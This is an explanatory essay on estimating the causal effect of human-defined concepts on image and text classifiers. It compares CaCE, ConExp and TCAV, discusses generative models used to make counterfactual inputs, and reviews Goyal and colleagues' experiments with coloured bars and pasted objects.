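# Measuring how much a classifier depends on a human-defined concept using conditional generative models

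## What it means for a classifier to depend on a concept

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each of several labels, such as 0.9 for "bicycle". A text classifier does the same for a review or a CV. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their scores using a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can find the reason for a score by reading those numbers, so the field of explainable AI develops other ways to find it.

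Early explanation methods gave an importance weight to each input feature, such as a single pixel. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, object that such weights only mark regions of one picture, whereas people think in concepts. A concept here is a property a person can name, such as hair colour, the presence of a car, or the rudeness of a waiter. They describe a small experiment comparing the two kinds of explanation, in which fifty people had to work out whether a model relied on the object in an image or on the caption printed underneath it. Given maps of the important pixels, 52% answered correctly, barely better than chance. Given scores for the two concepts, computed from the model's internal activations by a method called TCAV, they were almost always right.

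Concept scores can also mislead when concepts are correlated in the training data. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, imagine a training set of photographs in which the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. The photographs are varied enough, and the classifier powerful enough, that it learns to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out of the pictures hardly changes the bicycle score. But pictures with cars still get high bicycle scores because most of them also contain bicycles, and many explanation methods will therefore list CAR as a reason for the label BICYCLE.

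Confounding can make a concept and a classifier's output vary together even when the concept does not affect the output, because the two share a common cause. For example, busy streets often contain both cars and bicycles, so a classifier that responds to bicycles but not cars may still give higher scores to images with cars. Inspecting the network's activations does not solve this problem, because a network may represent cars without using them in its decision. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) treats the inference that a model uses a concept because it encodes it as a common mistake.

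### Interventions and the causal concept effect

Editing out the cars is an example of an intervention. The notation do(C = c) means setting concept C to the value c, rather than selecting inputs in which C already has that value. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an intervention as assigning a value to a variable and cutting the variable off from whatever would normally have determined it. Photographs selected because they contain cars will often show busy streets too, whereas adding a car to a photograph leaves the street as it was. Such an edit produces a counterfactual input, a version of the original in which one concept is different and everything that does not depend on it is the same.

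To turn this into a number, Goyal and his co-authors treat an image as the product of its concepts:

$$I = g(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k, \varepsilon)$$

I is the image, C₀ to C_k are the concepts (each 1 if present and 0 if absent), and ε is random noise that covers everything else, such as the exact position of each object. The function g is the generative process, whatever it is that turns a list of concepts into pixels. The causal concept effect, or CaCE, of concept C₀ on a classifier f is then

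$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)]$$

Here f(I) is the classifier's score for the image, and 𝔼 with the subscript g is the average over the images that g produces. The formula gives the average score with the concept put into every image, minus the average score with it removed from every image. Medical statisticians call the same quantity the average treatment effect, with a drug in place of the concept and the patient's recovery in place of the score. For a concept with more than two values, such as hair colour, one picks two to compare.

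The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail when concepts are mutually exclusive. For example, adding "night" to a picture means removing "bright sunshine".

A CaCE is defined only relative to the generative process g in its subscript. Anyone with access to f can run the second half of the chain, from image to score, but the first half can be almost anything. Goyal and his co-authors mention two extremes: the very complex natural process that gives rise to photographs of streets, and a controlled process that pastes one fixed picture of a car onto an existing image. Suppose a classifier's bicycle score drops only when a car hides part of the bicycle. The CaCE of cars is zero if g always pastes the car into an empty corner but negative if g places cars as real traffic does, and each value is correct for its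 own g. The CaCE also depends on how g mixes the other concepts. If a classifier responds to cars only in night scenes, doubling the proportion of night scenes doubles the CaCE.

### What goes wrong without the intervention

Leave the do out of the formula and the result is the conditional difference, which Goyal and his co-authors call ConExp and use as a baseline:

$$\mathrm{ConExp}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C = 0]$$

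This is the average score of the images that happen to have the concept minus the average score of those that don't. It is attractive because it requires only labels and no image editing.

Consider a classifier that returns 0.9 for any image with a bicycle and 0.1 for any image without one, and that ignores cars. Of 100 images with cars, 80 contain bicycles. Of 100 images without cars, 20 do. The average score in the first group is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and in the second it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. ConExp is therefore 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, on a scale where the maximum is 1. The CaCE is 0, because adding or removing a car changes no score at all. The entire 0.48 comes from the bicycles: they are worth 0.8 points each, they are 60 percentage points more frequent in the car images, and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. (A correlation of 0.8, as in the example of Goyal and his co-authors, is stronger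 still. With 90 bicycles in one group and 10 in the other, ConExp would reach 0.64.)

ConExp can understate a classifier's dependence on a concept as well as exaggerate it, so a low value does not rule out dependence. The following results are for two more imaginary classifiers given the same 200 images.

| Classifier | Bicycle and car | Bicycle only | Car only | Neither | ConExp of cars | CaCE of cars |
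|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores cars | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Cars raise the score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.2 |
| Cars lower the score | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |

The last classifier has a serious defect, because it subtracts 0.3 from its bicycle score whenever a car is present. ConExp is still exactly zero, because the bicycles that appear with the cars raise the score enough to offset the reduction. TCAV also relies on correlations and is not protected against confounding either.

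### One input or the average over many

CaCE describes the classifier's general behaviour. Often the interest lies in one decision: did the car matter for *this* picture? Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, a study of classifiers for restaurant reviews, define an individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) for the purpose:

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}(x, c') = \mathbb{E}_g[f(X) \mid do(C = c',\ U = u)] - f(x)$$

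Here x is the actual input, in which concept C has the value c, and c′ is the value to try instead. U stands for the circumstances behind an input, and u for those that produced x, so fixing U = u keeps the street, light and camera the same. X is the input that would have resulted in those circumstances if C had been c′. The formula still takes an average because g's output may vary randomly even when the circumstances are fixed. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) removes this variation by fixing every source of randomness in the process that generates its texts, so the ICaCE becomes the difference between the counterfactual input's score and the original's.

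Averaging such differences over many inputs, always subtracting in the same direction, gives an estimate of the CaCE. Opposite effects can cancel in this average. If a car adds 0.3 to the score in half of all pictures and subtracts 0.3 in the other half, the CaCE is zero even though the classifier responds to the car in every picture. Abraham and his co-authors also define an absolute causal concept effect to stop the change from c to c′ and the change back from cancelling. It does not reveal the mixed pattern in this example because it takes the absolute value after averaging over inputs. Detecting that pattern requires looking at the individual effects.

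Researchers disagree about which quantity to prioritize. Abraham and colleagues think the most practical question is why a model gave a particular output for an actual input, so they build their tests on the ICaCE. Goyal and his co-authors prefer the average because they consider it more informative about a model's robustness and about whether to deploy it. The ICaCE suits a rejected applicant, while the average suits an auditor.

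### Why images and text need a generator

None of this would require special methods if the data were in a table. A bank's classifier, for example, might receive an applicant's income as a number in one column, and we could intervene on income by changing that number and running the classifier again. Bjøru and colleagues point out that an explanation method for tables doesn't need a generator if the columns are meaningful concepts.

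A photograph has no single variable that records whether it contains a car. The car appears as a few thousand pixels, which differ from image to image, along with its shadow and perhaps a reflection in a shop window. It also hides a stretch of road, so removing the car means inventing that road. Goyal et al. give a harder case, the effect of the concept MALE on a classifier for doctors. The ideal intervention would replace every male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. They also note a trade-off, since single pixels are trivial to change but allow an enormous number of combinations, while concepts are few but hard to change.

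Statisticians who cannot intervene usually adjust for confounders by comparing cases that are alike in every relevant respect except the one under study. This works in the worked example. Among the pictures with bicycles, the first classifier's score is 0.9 with or without a car, and the spurious 0.48 disappears. But it works because bicycles are the only confounder and every picture is labeled for them. Nobody has a complete list of what tends to accompany what in natural photographs, so Goyal and colleagues instead propose producing the counterfactual images with a conditional generative model, which takes a concept value as one of its inputs and produces a matching image or text. Four kinds of conditional generative model appear in this literature.

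*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE). It consists of two neural networks, which *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) describes as approximate inverses of each other. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over short lists of numbers, called latent vectors, and the decoder turns a latent vector back into an image. In a conditional VAE, the decoder also receives the value of the concept. If we decode the same latent vector twice, flipping the concept value the second time, the two images should differ only in the concept. They may also differ in other ways because the VAE learns from the same confounded photographs as the classifier. For example, when the concept value is changed to add a bicycle, the decoder may also add a car. A change the generator makes besides the one requested is called an off-target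 change, and any effect it has on the classifier's score is included in the estimate.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. One produces images from random numbers, and the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs, which forces the first to make more realistic images. GAN images are usually sharper than those of a VAE, which tend to be blurry. However, *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes GANs as often unstable to train. A basic GAN also has no encoder, so editing an existing photograph requires either searching for the random numbers that reproduce it or building a GAN that accepts a photograph as input.

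Diffusion models have largely taken over from both; *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) credits them with surpassing GANs on many benchmarks, above all in the variety of what they produce and in the reliability of their training. They work by undoing noise. Training images receive random noise in many small steps until nothing else is left, and a network learns to predict the noise in a picture at any step. Starting from pure noise and removing the predicted noise bit by bit then yields a new image. To steer the result, a common technique has the network predict the noise twice at each step, once with the instruction y (a label or a line of text) and once without it, and combines the two predictions:

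$$\hat{\epsilon} = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(x_t, t, y) - w\,\epsilon(x_t, t, \varnothing)$$

Here x_t is the noisy image at step t, ε( ) is the network's prediction, ∅ marks the absence of an instruction, and the weight w sets the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the output follows the instruction. To edit a photograph, one adds noise to it for only some of the steps, then removes the noise using the new instruction. More noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original.

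For text, the generator is a large language model with written instructions. Gat and colleagues tell the model which concept to change, its old and new values, and which confounding concepts to hold fixed. They may also allow certain other concepts to change as a result. The model needs no special training. The rewrite is an approximation because nobody has access to the full process that led a real reviewer to write a review.

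### How much a concept matters, and the smallest change that flips a decision

A much larger literature uses the word "counterfactual" for something else. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person whom a bank refuses a loan on an income of £30,000 and who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The explanation is the smallest change to the input that produces a different decision. To find it, they look for an input x′ that minimises

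$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where x is the original input, y′ the desired output, d a measure of distance between two inputs, and λ a weight that they increase until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The search fixes the outcome and looks for the change. A CaCE fixes the change and measures the outcome, which may turn out to be nothing. To keep the two apart, Bjøru and colleagues call the smallest-change kind "contrastive" and reserve "counterfactual" for its meaning in the theory of causation.

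In images, pixel changes too faint to see can flip a classifier's decision without explaining it. Oueslati and colleagues therefore require a visual counterfactual explanation to change the prediction, stay close to the original image, and look realistic. Diffusion models are now the usual way to make these images realistic, and much current work aims to make the methods faster and more precise. For example, *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) edits only the regions that affect the decision and reports being more than 30 times faster than its baseline.

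The two lines of work thus often use the same generators, but an answer to one question is a poor substitute for an answer to the other. The loan applicant learns a threshold, not how much income matters in general. More seriously, a concept may matter even if the smallest change leaves it unaltered. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam, using data known to yield classifiers biased against black students. They then searched for the smallest changes that would bring each student to an average score. These changes altered race for black students but not for white students, so a white student might conclude from the explanation that race had played no part. Wachter and colleagues warn against that inference. The ICaCE requires setting race to its other value for every student, whether or not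 a search would have changed it.

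## Coloured bars, digits and pasted objects, where the exact effect is known

We don't know what score a classifier would have given a street photograph if the car had not been there, so a method that estimates the CaCE from generated images should first be tested on images where the exact effect can be calculated. Goyal and colleagues make such images with a program they control. They draw each picture twice with one concept changed, run the classifier on both versions and average the difference over a test set, which gives the exact effect for that program. Their experiments, from 2019 and a 2020 revision of the same paper, are the founding evidence for estimating a CaCE with a conditional generative model, though the models they use are small by today's standards.

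### Three sets of images

The simplest images contain a single bar, either red or green. The classifier, a network of three fully connected layers, classifies each bar as horizontal or vertical, and the concept is colour. Goyal and colleagues vary how often each colour occurs in each class. In one training set, 99% of the horizontal bars are red but only 1% of the vertical ones are, so colour predicts the answer almost as well as orientation does. To compute the exact effect, they recolour every bar in the test set and record how the classifier's output changes.

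The network's dependence on colour is hard to guess from the training data. When 90% of the bars in one class and 10% in the other are red, the correlation between colour and orientation is 0.8, as in the example of the cars and bicycles. Given enough training images, the network still does not use colour, and the exact effect is 0. When the shares are 98% and 2%, the correlation is 0.96 and the exact effect is 0.476, so turning a green bar red raises the score for "horizontal" by nearly half the scale on average.

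The second set, COCO-Miniplaces, looks more like ordinary photography. It consists of photographs of places, some with an object pasted in from another photograph. The class is the kind of place and the concept is the presence of the object. Goyal and colleagues always paste the same object, at the same size and in the same position. Two scene categories picked at random usually differed so much that the object's exact effect on the classifier was zero, so they chose bathrooms and showers, the most easily confused pair of the hundred categories. The classifier is ResNet-50, a standard network for photographs, which they first trained on all hundred categories and then adapted to these two.

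*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out that pasting an object into a real scene does not show whether a network trained on the result will use the object. This is not a problem for Goyal and colleagues, who measure the dependence by running the classifier on the same scene with and without the object, rather than inferring it from the dataset's design. It matters more that the object is fixed, because a generator then has to learn only one patch of pixels, which is much easier than adding cars of every make to streets of every kind.

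The 2020 revision adds a coloured version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Colour is again the concept, but the task has ten labels instead of two, which changes how large an effect can be.

### Two estimates from one generator

Outside such experiments, the drawing program is unavailable, so a generator has to replace it. Goyal and colleagues use a conditional VAE whose encoder and decoder both receive an image's class label and its concept value. After training, changing the concept value changes the concept in the generated image, and they use this in two ways.

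Dec-CaCE needs only the decoder. It draws a latent vector z at random, picks a label l, and decodes the pair twice, once with the concept on and once with it off. The classifier scores both images. Repeating this S times and averaging gives

$$\text{Dec-CaCE} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big[f(D(z_s, l_s, 1)) - f(D(z_s, l_s, 0))\big]$$

where D is the decoder and its last input is the concept value. Neither image in a pair ever existed. Both come from the same decoder, so they share its faults, such as blur.

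EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image Iᵢ with label lᵢ and concept value cᵢ. The encoder turns it into a latent vector zᵢ, the decoder produces a version with the concept flipped, and the classifier's score for this version is compared with its score for the original:

$$\text{EncDec-CaCE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\big[f(I_i) - f(D(z_i, l_i, 1-c_i))\big]$$

The sign sᵢ is +1 if the original image has the concept and −1 if it lacks it, so the subtraction always runs in the same direction. Unlike Dec-CaCE, this version can measure how much the concept mattered for a single image or for a chosen group, such as the images the classifier got wrong.

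Giving the decoder the class label has a purpose beyond sharper pictures. In the bars, orientation is the confounder: red bars score high for "horizontal" mainly because most of them are horizontal. Holding the label fixed while switching the colour is meant to keep the bar's orientation as it was. Goyal and colleagues present both estimators as approximations to a standard formula for removing confounding, the backdoor adjustment:

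$$\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C_0 = c_0)] = \sum_{\mathbf{c}} \mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid C_0 = c_0,\ \mathbf{C} = \mathbf{c}]\;p(\mathbf{c})$$

Here **C** stands for all the other concepts, and p(**c**) is how often each combination of them occurs overall. For the bars, with equally many of each orientation, the formula averages the scores of red horizontal and red vertical bars with equal weight, then does the same for green. A network that ignores colour and classifies orientation perfectly averages ½ for both colours, so the difference is correctly 0.

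The formula is correct only if **C** includes every confounder. When it might not, Goyal and colleagues believe that adjusting for some confounders is usually better than adjusting for none. This is a reasonable assumption, although adjusting for the wrong variable can make an estimate worse. The only confounder in the coloured bars is labelled, so they test whether a generator gets a known answer right, but not how well it handles unlabelled confounders.

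### How TCAV computes its score

Goyal and colleagues compare their two estimators with ConExp, the plain difference between images with the concept and those without it, and with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The method needs access to the network's internals but no generator.

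Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter for the label "zebra". The analyst collects pictures of striped things (Kim and colleagues got results with 30) and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network up to a chosen layer. At that layer, each picture is represented by a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary between the striped points and the random ones. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side.

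For a picture x of a zebra, the next step is to ask whether the zebra score would rise or fall if the activations moved a tiny distance in the direction v. If a(x) is the list of activations and h the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra score, the rate of change is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. A vector trained on a meaningless set of pictures also produces a score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

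TCAV scores and CaCEs are therefore on different scales. TCAV runs from 0 to 1, and a concept without influence should score about 0.5. CaCE runs from −1 to 1, and such a concept has a CaCE of 0. TCAV also depends only on the direction of the change. If stripes raise the zebra score very slightly in every picture, the TCAV score is 1, the same as if stripes alone determined the classification. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of S(x) instead.

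### How close the estimates come

The table gives the results for bars and scenes. The two percentages are the shares of horizontal and vertical bars that are red or, for scenes, the shares of bathroom and shower pictures that contain the object. All effects are on the score for the first class, and both estimators work on pixels.

| Images and classifier | Share with the concept | Exact effect | ConExp | TCAV | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE |
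|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, three-layer network | 60% / 40% | 0.000 | 0.213 | 0.766 | at most 0.021 | at most 0.021 |
| | 99% / 1% | 0.585 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.592 | 0.304 |
| | 98% / 2% | 0.476 | 0.987 | 0.967 | 0.491 | 0.262 |
| | 99% / 50% | 0.395 | 0.699 | 0.968 | 0.444 | 0.041 |
| Scenes, ResNet-50 | 60% / 40% | 0.077 | 0.150 | 0.750 | 0.069 | 0.055 |
| | 99% / 1% | 0.611 | 0.741 | 1.000 | 0.542 | 0.566 |
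| | 98% / 2% | 0.584 | 0.711 | 1.000 | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| | 95% / 5% | 0.489 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.484 | 0.546 |
| | 99% / 50% | 0.226 | 0.365 | 1.000 | 0.173 | 0.199 |

Dec-CaCE is never more than 0.07 from the exact effect. Its performance on the bars at 99% and 1% is the most striking, since only one horizontal bar in a hundred is green and the decoder has few examples of that combination to learn from. (With no green horizontal bars at all it would have to guess, and so would any other method that relies on the training data alone.)

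ConExp includes the correlation between colour and orientation, as expected. At 60% and 40%, with equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal. A network that reads orientation perfectly and ignores colour would therefore have a ConExp of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Goyal and colleagues measured 0.213, so nearly all of that value comes from how they mixed the colours. ConExp exceeds the exact effect in all nine cases, but this depends on the concept and the label pushing the classifier's output in the same direction. The classifier in the earlier example that lowers its bicycle score for cars would reverse the result.

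In the scenes, TCAV cannot distinguish a moderate dependence from a strong one, a weakness that has little to do with confounding. In four of the five settings it returns 1.000, while the exact effect ranges from 0.226 to 0.611. The classifier uses the object in all four, so TCAV has the direction right.

TCAV fails more seriously on the bars. On the 60% and 40% set, the network does not depend on colour, but TCAV gives 0.766. On the 90% and 10% set, where the exact effect is also 0, it gives 1.0, the highest possible score. When the colours are evenly balanced between the classes, TCAV correctly shows no effect of colour, which suggests that the correlation between colour and class causes the error.

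### Why TCAV credits a concept that the network ignores

Yeh and colleagues suggest a mechanism, using an imaginary classifier that depends only on whether an animal is black or white. If 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black, the vectors for "cat" and "white" may be close together. A small step towards "cat" is then also a step towards "white", so the score changes. The same could happen with the bars. If most of the red examples are horizontal, a boundary between red and green is partly a boundary between horizontal and vertical.

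Nicolson and colleagues observed this in a synthetic dataset called Elements, in which each image contains several small shapes whose colour and texture they control. They trained networks on three versions. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely. In the second, only triangles can be red, but triangles can also have other colours. In the third, red and triangle always occur together. The similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" rises from one version to the next, and in the third it is close to the similarity of a concept with itself. For the class of striped triangles, TCAV gives high scores to stripes and triangles in the first version, and also to red in the second.

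The network trained on the second version recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably does not use red. That is plausible, but this result is weaker evidence than an exact effect, because a network can make no mistakes and still be a little more confident when a triangle is red. Recolouring the triangles and comparing the scores would show whether red affects them, and this would be easy to do with the program that draws the dataset.

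They also found that a concept's measured influence can depend on the layer. For the class of solid red squares, the concept "cross" has a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. They therefore recommend computing the vector at several layers and checking whether related concepts have similar vectors before trusting a high score.

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) made the closest later check of TCAV against known interventions. In one dataset, of microscope images of lymph nodes, they raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue before training so that a network could use contrast as a shortcut. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded the change in the prediction, which is an exact individual effect. In another dataset, they replaced the surface of clothes with textures such as spirals and zigzags,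 which they could blend in varying amounts.

They then tested how often the derivative behind TCAV correctly picks the more sensitive of two images, where guessing would be right half the time. It was right for 45% of pairs in the microscope images and 53% in the clothes. Their own variant, RCAV, uses the same kind of concept vector, but takes a step of definite size along it and runs the rest of the network on the result. RCAV was right for 92% and 64% of pairs. The comparison is a little unfair to TCAV, which was designed to describe whole classes rather than single images, and which got 68% to 70% of the microscope pairs right at three deeper layers of the same network.

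Pfau and colleagues also tested concepts that should be irrelevant, such as colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks. With TCAV, the concept was significant at every layer tested, a false positive rate of 100%, compared with 0% for RCAV after correction for multiple tests. Some of these positives may be real, because nobody knows for certain that a network doesn't use texture to recognise sharks. But much of the problem comes from TCAV's t-test, which underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. Replacing it with a test that shuffles the labels of the concept pictures reduced TCAV's false positive rate for sharks from 100% to 60%.

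Their analysis also helps explain the many scores of exactly 1.000 in the table. A network behaves more like a linear function in the layers closer to its output. For a linear function, a step in a given direction changes every input's score by the same amount, so the share of positive changes can only be 0 or 1. If the vector for "red" points even slightly towards "horizontal", every horizontal bar then counts as evidence that red matters.

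### Where the comparison with a real image goes wrong

EncDec-CaCE does much worse than Dec-CaCE on the bars, although both use the same VAE. At 99% and 1%, its estimate is about half the exact effect. At 99% and 50%, its estimate is 0.041 and the exact effect is 0.395, a larger error than ConExp's. Anyone who relied on that estimate would conclude that the network hardly uses colour. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that EncDec-CaCE underestimates the effect but do not explain why.

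A likely cause, though this is an inference, is that the method compares a real image with a generated one. The two differ in the concept and in whatever the VAE failed to reproduce. Writing c for the original concept value and c̃ for the flipped one, and leaving out the label, one can split the difference in two:

$$f(I) - f(D(z,\tilde c)) = \big[f(I) - f(D(z,c))\big] + \big[f(D(z,c)) - f(D(z,\tilde c))\big]$$

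The first bracket is reconstruction error, the change in score from passing the image through the VAE without changing any concept. The second is the effect of flipping the concept within the generated images. Dec-CaCE has no reconstruction error term because both of its images are generated.

Some of the error cancels in the average. Suppose reconstruction lowers the score for "horizontal" by 0.1 for every bar. The effect then looks 0.1 too large when the original bar is red and 0.1 too small when it is green, so the error cancels out if there are equally many of each. In the set with 99% and 50%, about three bars in four are red, so such an error would not cancel out. EncDec-CaCE has its worst result on this set.

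But a uniform shift cannot explain all of the error, because at 99% and 1% the two colours are equally common and the estimate is still 0.28 too low. Reconstruction would have to affect red and green bars differently. Alternatively, the latent vector may have retained some information about the original colour, so that the decoder only partly switches it. Photographs are harder to reconstruct than bars, yet on the pixels of the scenes EncDec-CaCE is on average slightly closer to the exact effect than Dec-CaCE, with a mean error of 0.036 against 0.040. Perhaps ResNet-50 tolerates blur better than a three-layer network does.

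One could separate these explanations by decoding each latent vector twice, with the original concept value and with the flipped one, and comparing the two generated images. If the estimate rises to the known effect, reconstruction error was the cause. If it stays low, flipping the concept value changes the image too little. A later method for reward models similarly rewrites each text twice to correct for imperfect rewrites.

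### Simpler generators and larger classifiers

Generating every pixel of a photograph is difficult for a VAE, so Goyal and colleagues also train one on image embeddings, the much shorter lists of numbers that an intermediate layer of the classifier computes from each image. The VAE generates an embedding with the concept on or off, and the remaining layers of the classifier turn it into a score. This version requires access to the inside of the network, whereas the pixel version works on any classifier that returns scores.

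The easier task gives worse estimates. On the scenes, Dec-CaCE has a mean error of 0.063 with embeddings, compared with 0.040 with pixels. The mean error of EncDec-CaCE rises far more, from 0.036 with pixels to 0.141 with embeddings. At 99% and 1%, for instance, it estimates an exact effect of 0.611 as 0.423, and at 99% and 50% it estimates 0.226 as 0.082. Its mean error with embeddings is larger than that of ConExp, 0.124, even though ConExp uses no generator and does not correct for confounding. ConExp overestimates the effect, whereas EncDec-CaCE underestimates it.

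On the scenes, nineteen of the two methods' twenty estimates, with pixels or embeddings, are below the exact effect. The generator may render the object faintly, so that switching it on moves the score less than the real object would, but Goyal and colleagues do not test this. On the bars, Dec-CaCE slightly overestimates the effect.

The classifier is a three-layer network for the bars and ResNet-50 for the scenes. Dec-CaCE remains accurate on the scenes, though somewhat less so in the heavily confounded settings. At 99% and 1%, its error rises from 0.007 on the bars to 0.069 on the scenes. The larger classifier can't be singled out as the cause, because the images also became more complicated. The 2019 tables give no margins of error, so some of the smaller gaps between the methods may be due to chance.

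### Concepts with more than two values

A bar that is red or green has one possible change of colour. If a concept has N values, there are several ways to define its effect. Abraham and colleagues compare one pair of values at a time, from c to c′. The 2020 version of the paper by Goyal and colleagues instead compares one value with all the others together. In the notation used here, its formula amounts to

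$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \neq k}\mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C=c_j)]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C=c_k)]$$

where c_k is the value under study. The divisor is wrong. The sum leaves out c_k and so has N − 1 terms, but the formula divides it by N.

If a concept has no effect, every average in the formula equals the classifier's mean output, m. The sum is then (N − 1)m, and dividing it by N gives m − m/N. Subtracting the final term, m, leaves −m/N instead of 0. For a classifier with a mean output of 0.5 and a concept with three values, the error is −0.17, about twice the size of the exact effect of the pasted object at 60% and 40%. For ten colours and a mean output of 0.1, which is typical with ten equally common digits, the error is only −0.01.

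Dividing by N − 1 turns the first term into a true average:

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq k}\mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C=c_j)]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C=c_k)]$$

With the correction, a concept without effect scores 0, and for N = 2 the formula reduces to the ordinary difference between two values, unlike the printed version. The mistake cannot affect the results for bars and scenes, because the concept there has two values and the original definition of CaCE applies. The corrected formula still gives all the alternatives equal weight, so a colour that almost never occurs counts as much as a common one.

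### Two checks that need no exact effect

An auditor of a real classifier has no exact effect to compare their estimate with. For this situation, Goyal and colleagues propose two checks, each using a concept whose effect the auditor can predict.

The first check treats the class label itself as the concept. If a classifier is good at recognising the digit 3, changing the label from 3 to 8 in the generator should change the classifier's output drastically. If the output barely changes, the generator has probably failed to learn how labels relate to images. Goyal and colleagues report a value of 0.152 for this check, which is 76% of the maximum of 0.2. A perfect classifier with ten labels would reach that maximum. When a 3 becomes an 8, its score for "3" falls from 1 to 0, its score for "8" rises from 0 to 1, and the other eight scores stay at 0. The average absolute change over all ten scores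 is therefore (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2.

The meaning of the 0.152 is somewhat uncertain. The 2020 version labels it GT-CaCE, its name for the exact effect. If the label is correct, the number comes from real interventions on the images and shows that the classifier responds to digits, but is not evidence about the VAE. If the label is a mistake and the number comes from generated images, the check works as intended.

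The second check uses a dummy concept that each image has with probability 0.5, independently of everything else. Its effect on the classifier should be close to zero, and the reported value is 0.003.

Goyal and colleagues warn that an estimate can be wrong even when the generator passes both checks, though failing either one suggests that the estimate is substantially wrong. For example, a generator might draw the correct digit for each label and ignore the dummy, but also thicken the strokes whenever it turns a digit red. It would pass both checks, but if the classifier responds to stroke thickness, the generator would produce a false effect of colour. The first check tests how the generator handles the label, not how it handles colour. The second cannot detect whether the generator confuses one concept with another, which is the main danger when concepts are correlated, because the dummy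 is independent of everything in the images.

The bars at 60% and 40% are a harder test of the same kind, because colour is correlated with the label but again has no effect. Both estimators still return at most 0.021. An auditor could run a similar test by adding a harmless mark to most images of one class and few of another, training a copy of the classifier that demonstrably ignores the mark, and checking that the estimate is near zero.

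### Later tests

No one seems to have published a repeat of these experiments with a newer generator. *Cause and Effect* (2021), which proposes a different way to explain networks through concepts, objects that CaCE needs either highly controllable data or very accurate generative models, and that neither may be available. The results above partly support this objection, since even a single pasted object produced visible errors. Generators have improved a great deal since then, and other researchers have tested newer ones on images from a known process, but they evaluated the images themselves rather than a classifier's dependence on a concept.

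*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) compares diffusion models with VAEs on Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose thickness, slant and brightness follow equations chosen by the experimenters. After using a generator to change a digit's slant, the experimenters can measure the new digit's slant, thickness and brightness directly to see whether the slant changed as intended and what else changed.

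*Causal-Adapter* (2025) separates several ways in which a counterfactual image can go wrong. Two of its measures are composition, which is how well a generator reproduces an image when no concept is changed, and minimality, which is how little the concepts other than the requested one change. Composition corresponds to the reconstruction error in EncDec-CaCE, and minimality to off-target changes. But composition is a distance between images, and a difference too faint for a person to notice may still change a classifier's score. To find out how much reconstruction error distorts an estimate, one would have to run the classifier on both the originals and the reconstructions.

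Such measurements are less conclusive when the generating process is unknown. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) tests counterfactual generators on Morpho-MNIST and on medical images. It can check precisely whether the concepts in a generated digit follow the equations that produced the data, but there are no such equations for the medical images.

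## Age, grey hair and glasses, where one concept causes another

Age affects other features of a person, unlike the colour of a bar, which can change without changing anything else about the bar. As people get older, their hair tends to turn grey and more of them wear glasses. Anyone who measures how much a face classifier depends on age must therefore decide what happens to the hair when a young face becomes old. Keeping the original hair leaves out any effect that age has on the classifier through hair colour. Letting the hair turn grey as often as it does in life includes that effect, but requires a model of how concepts cause one another.

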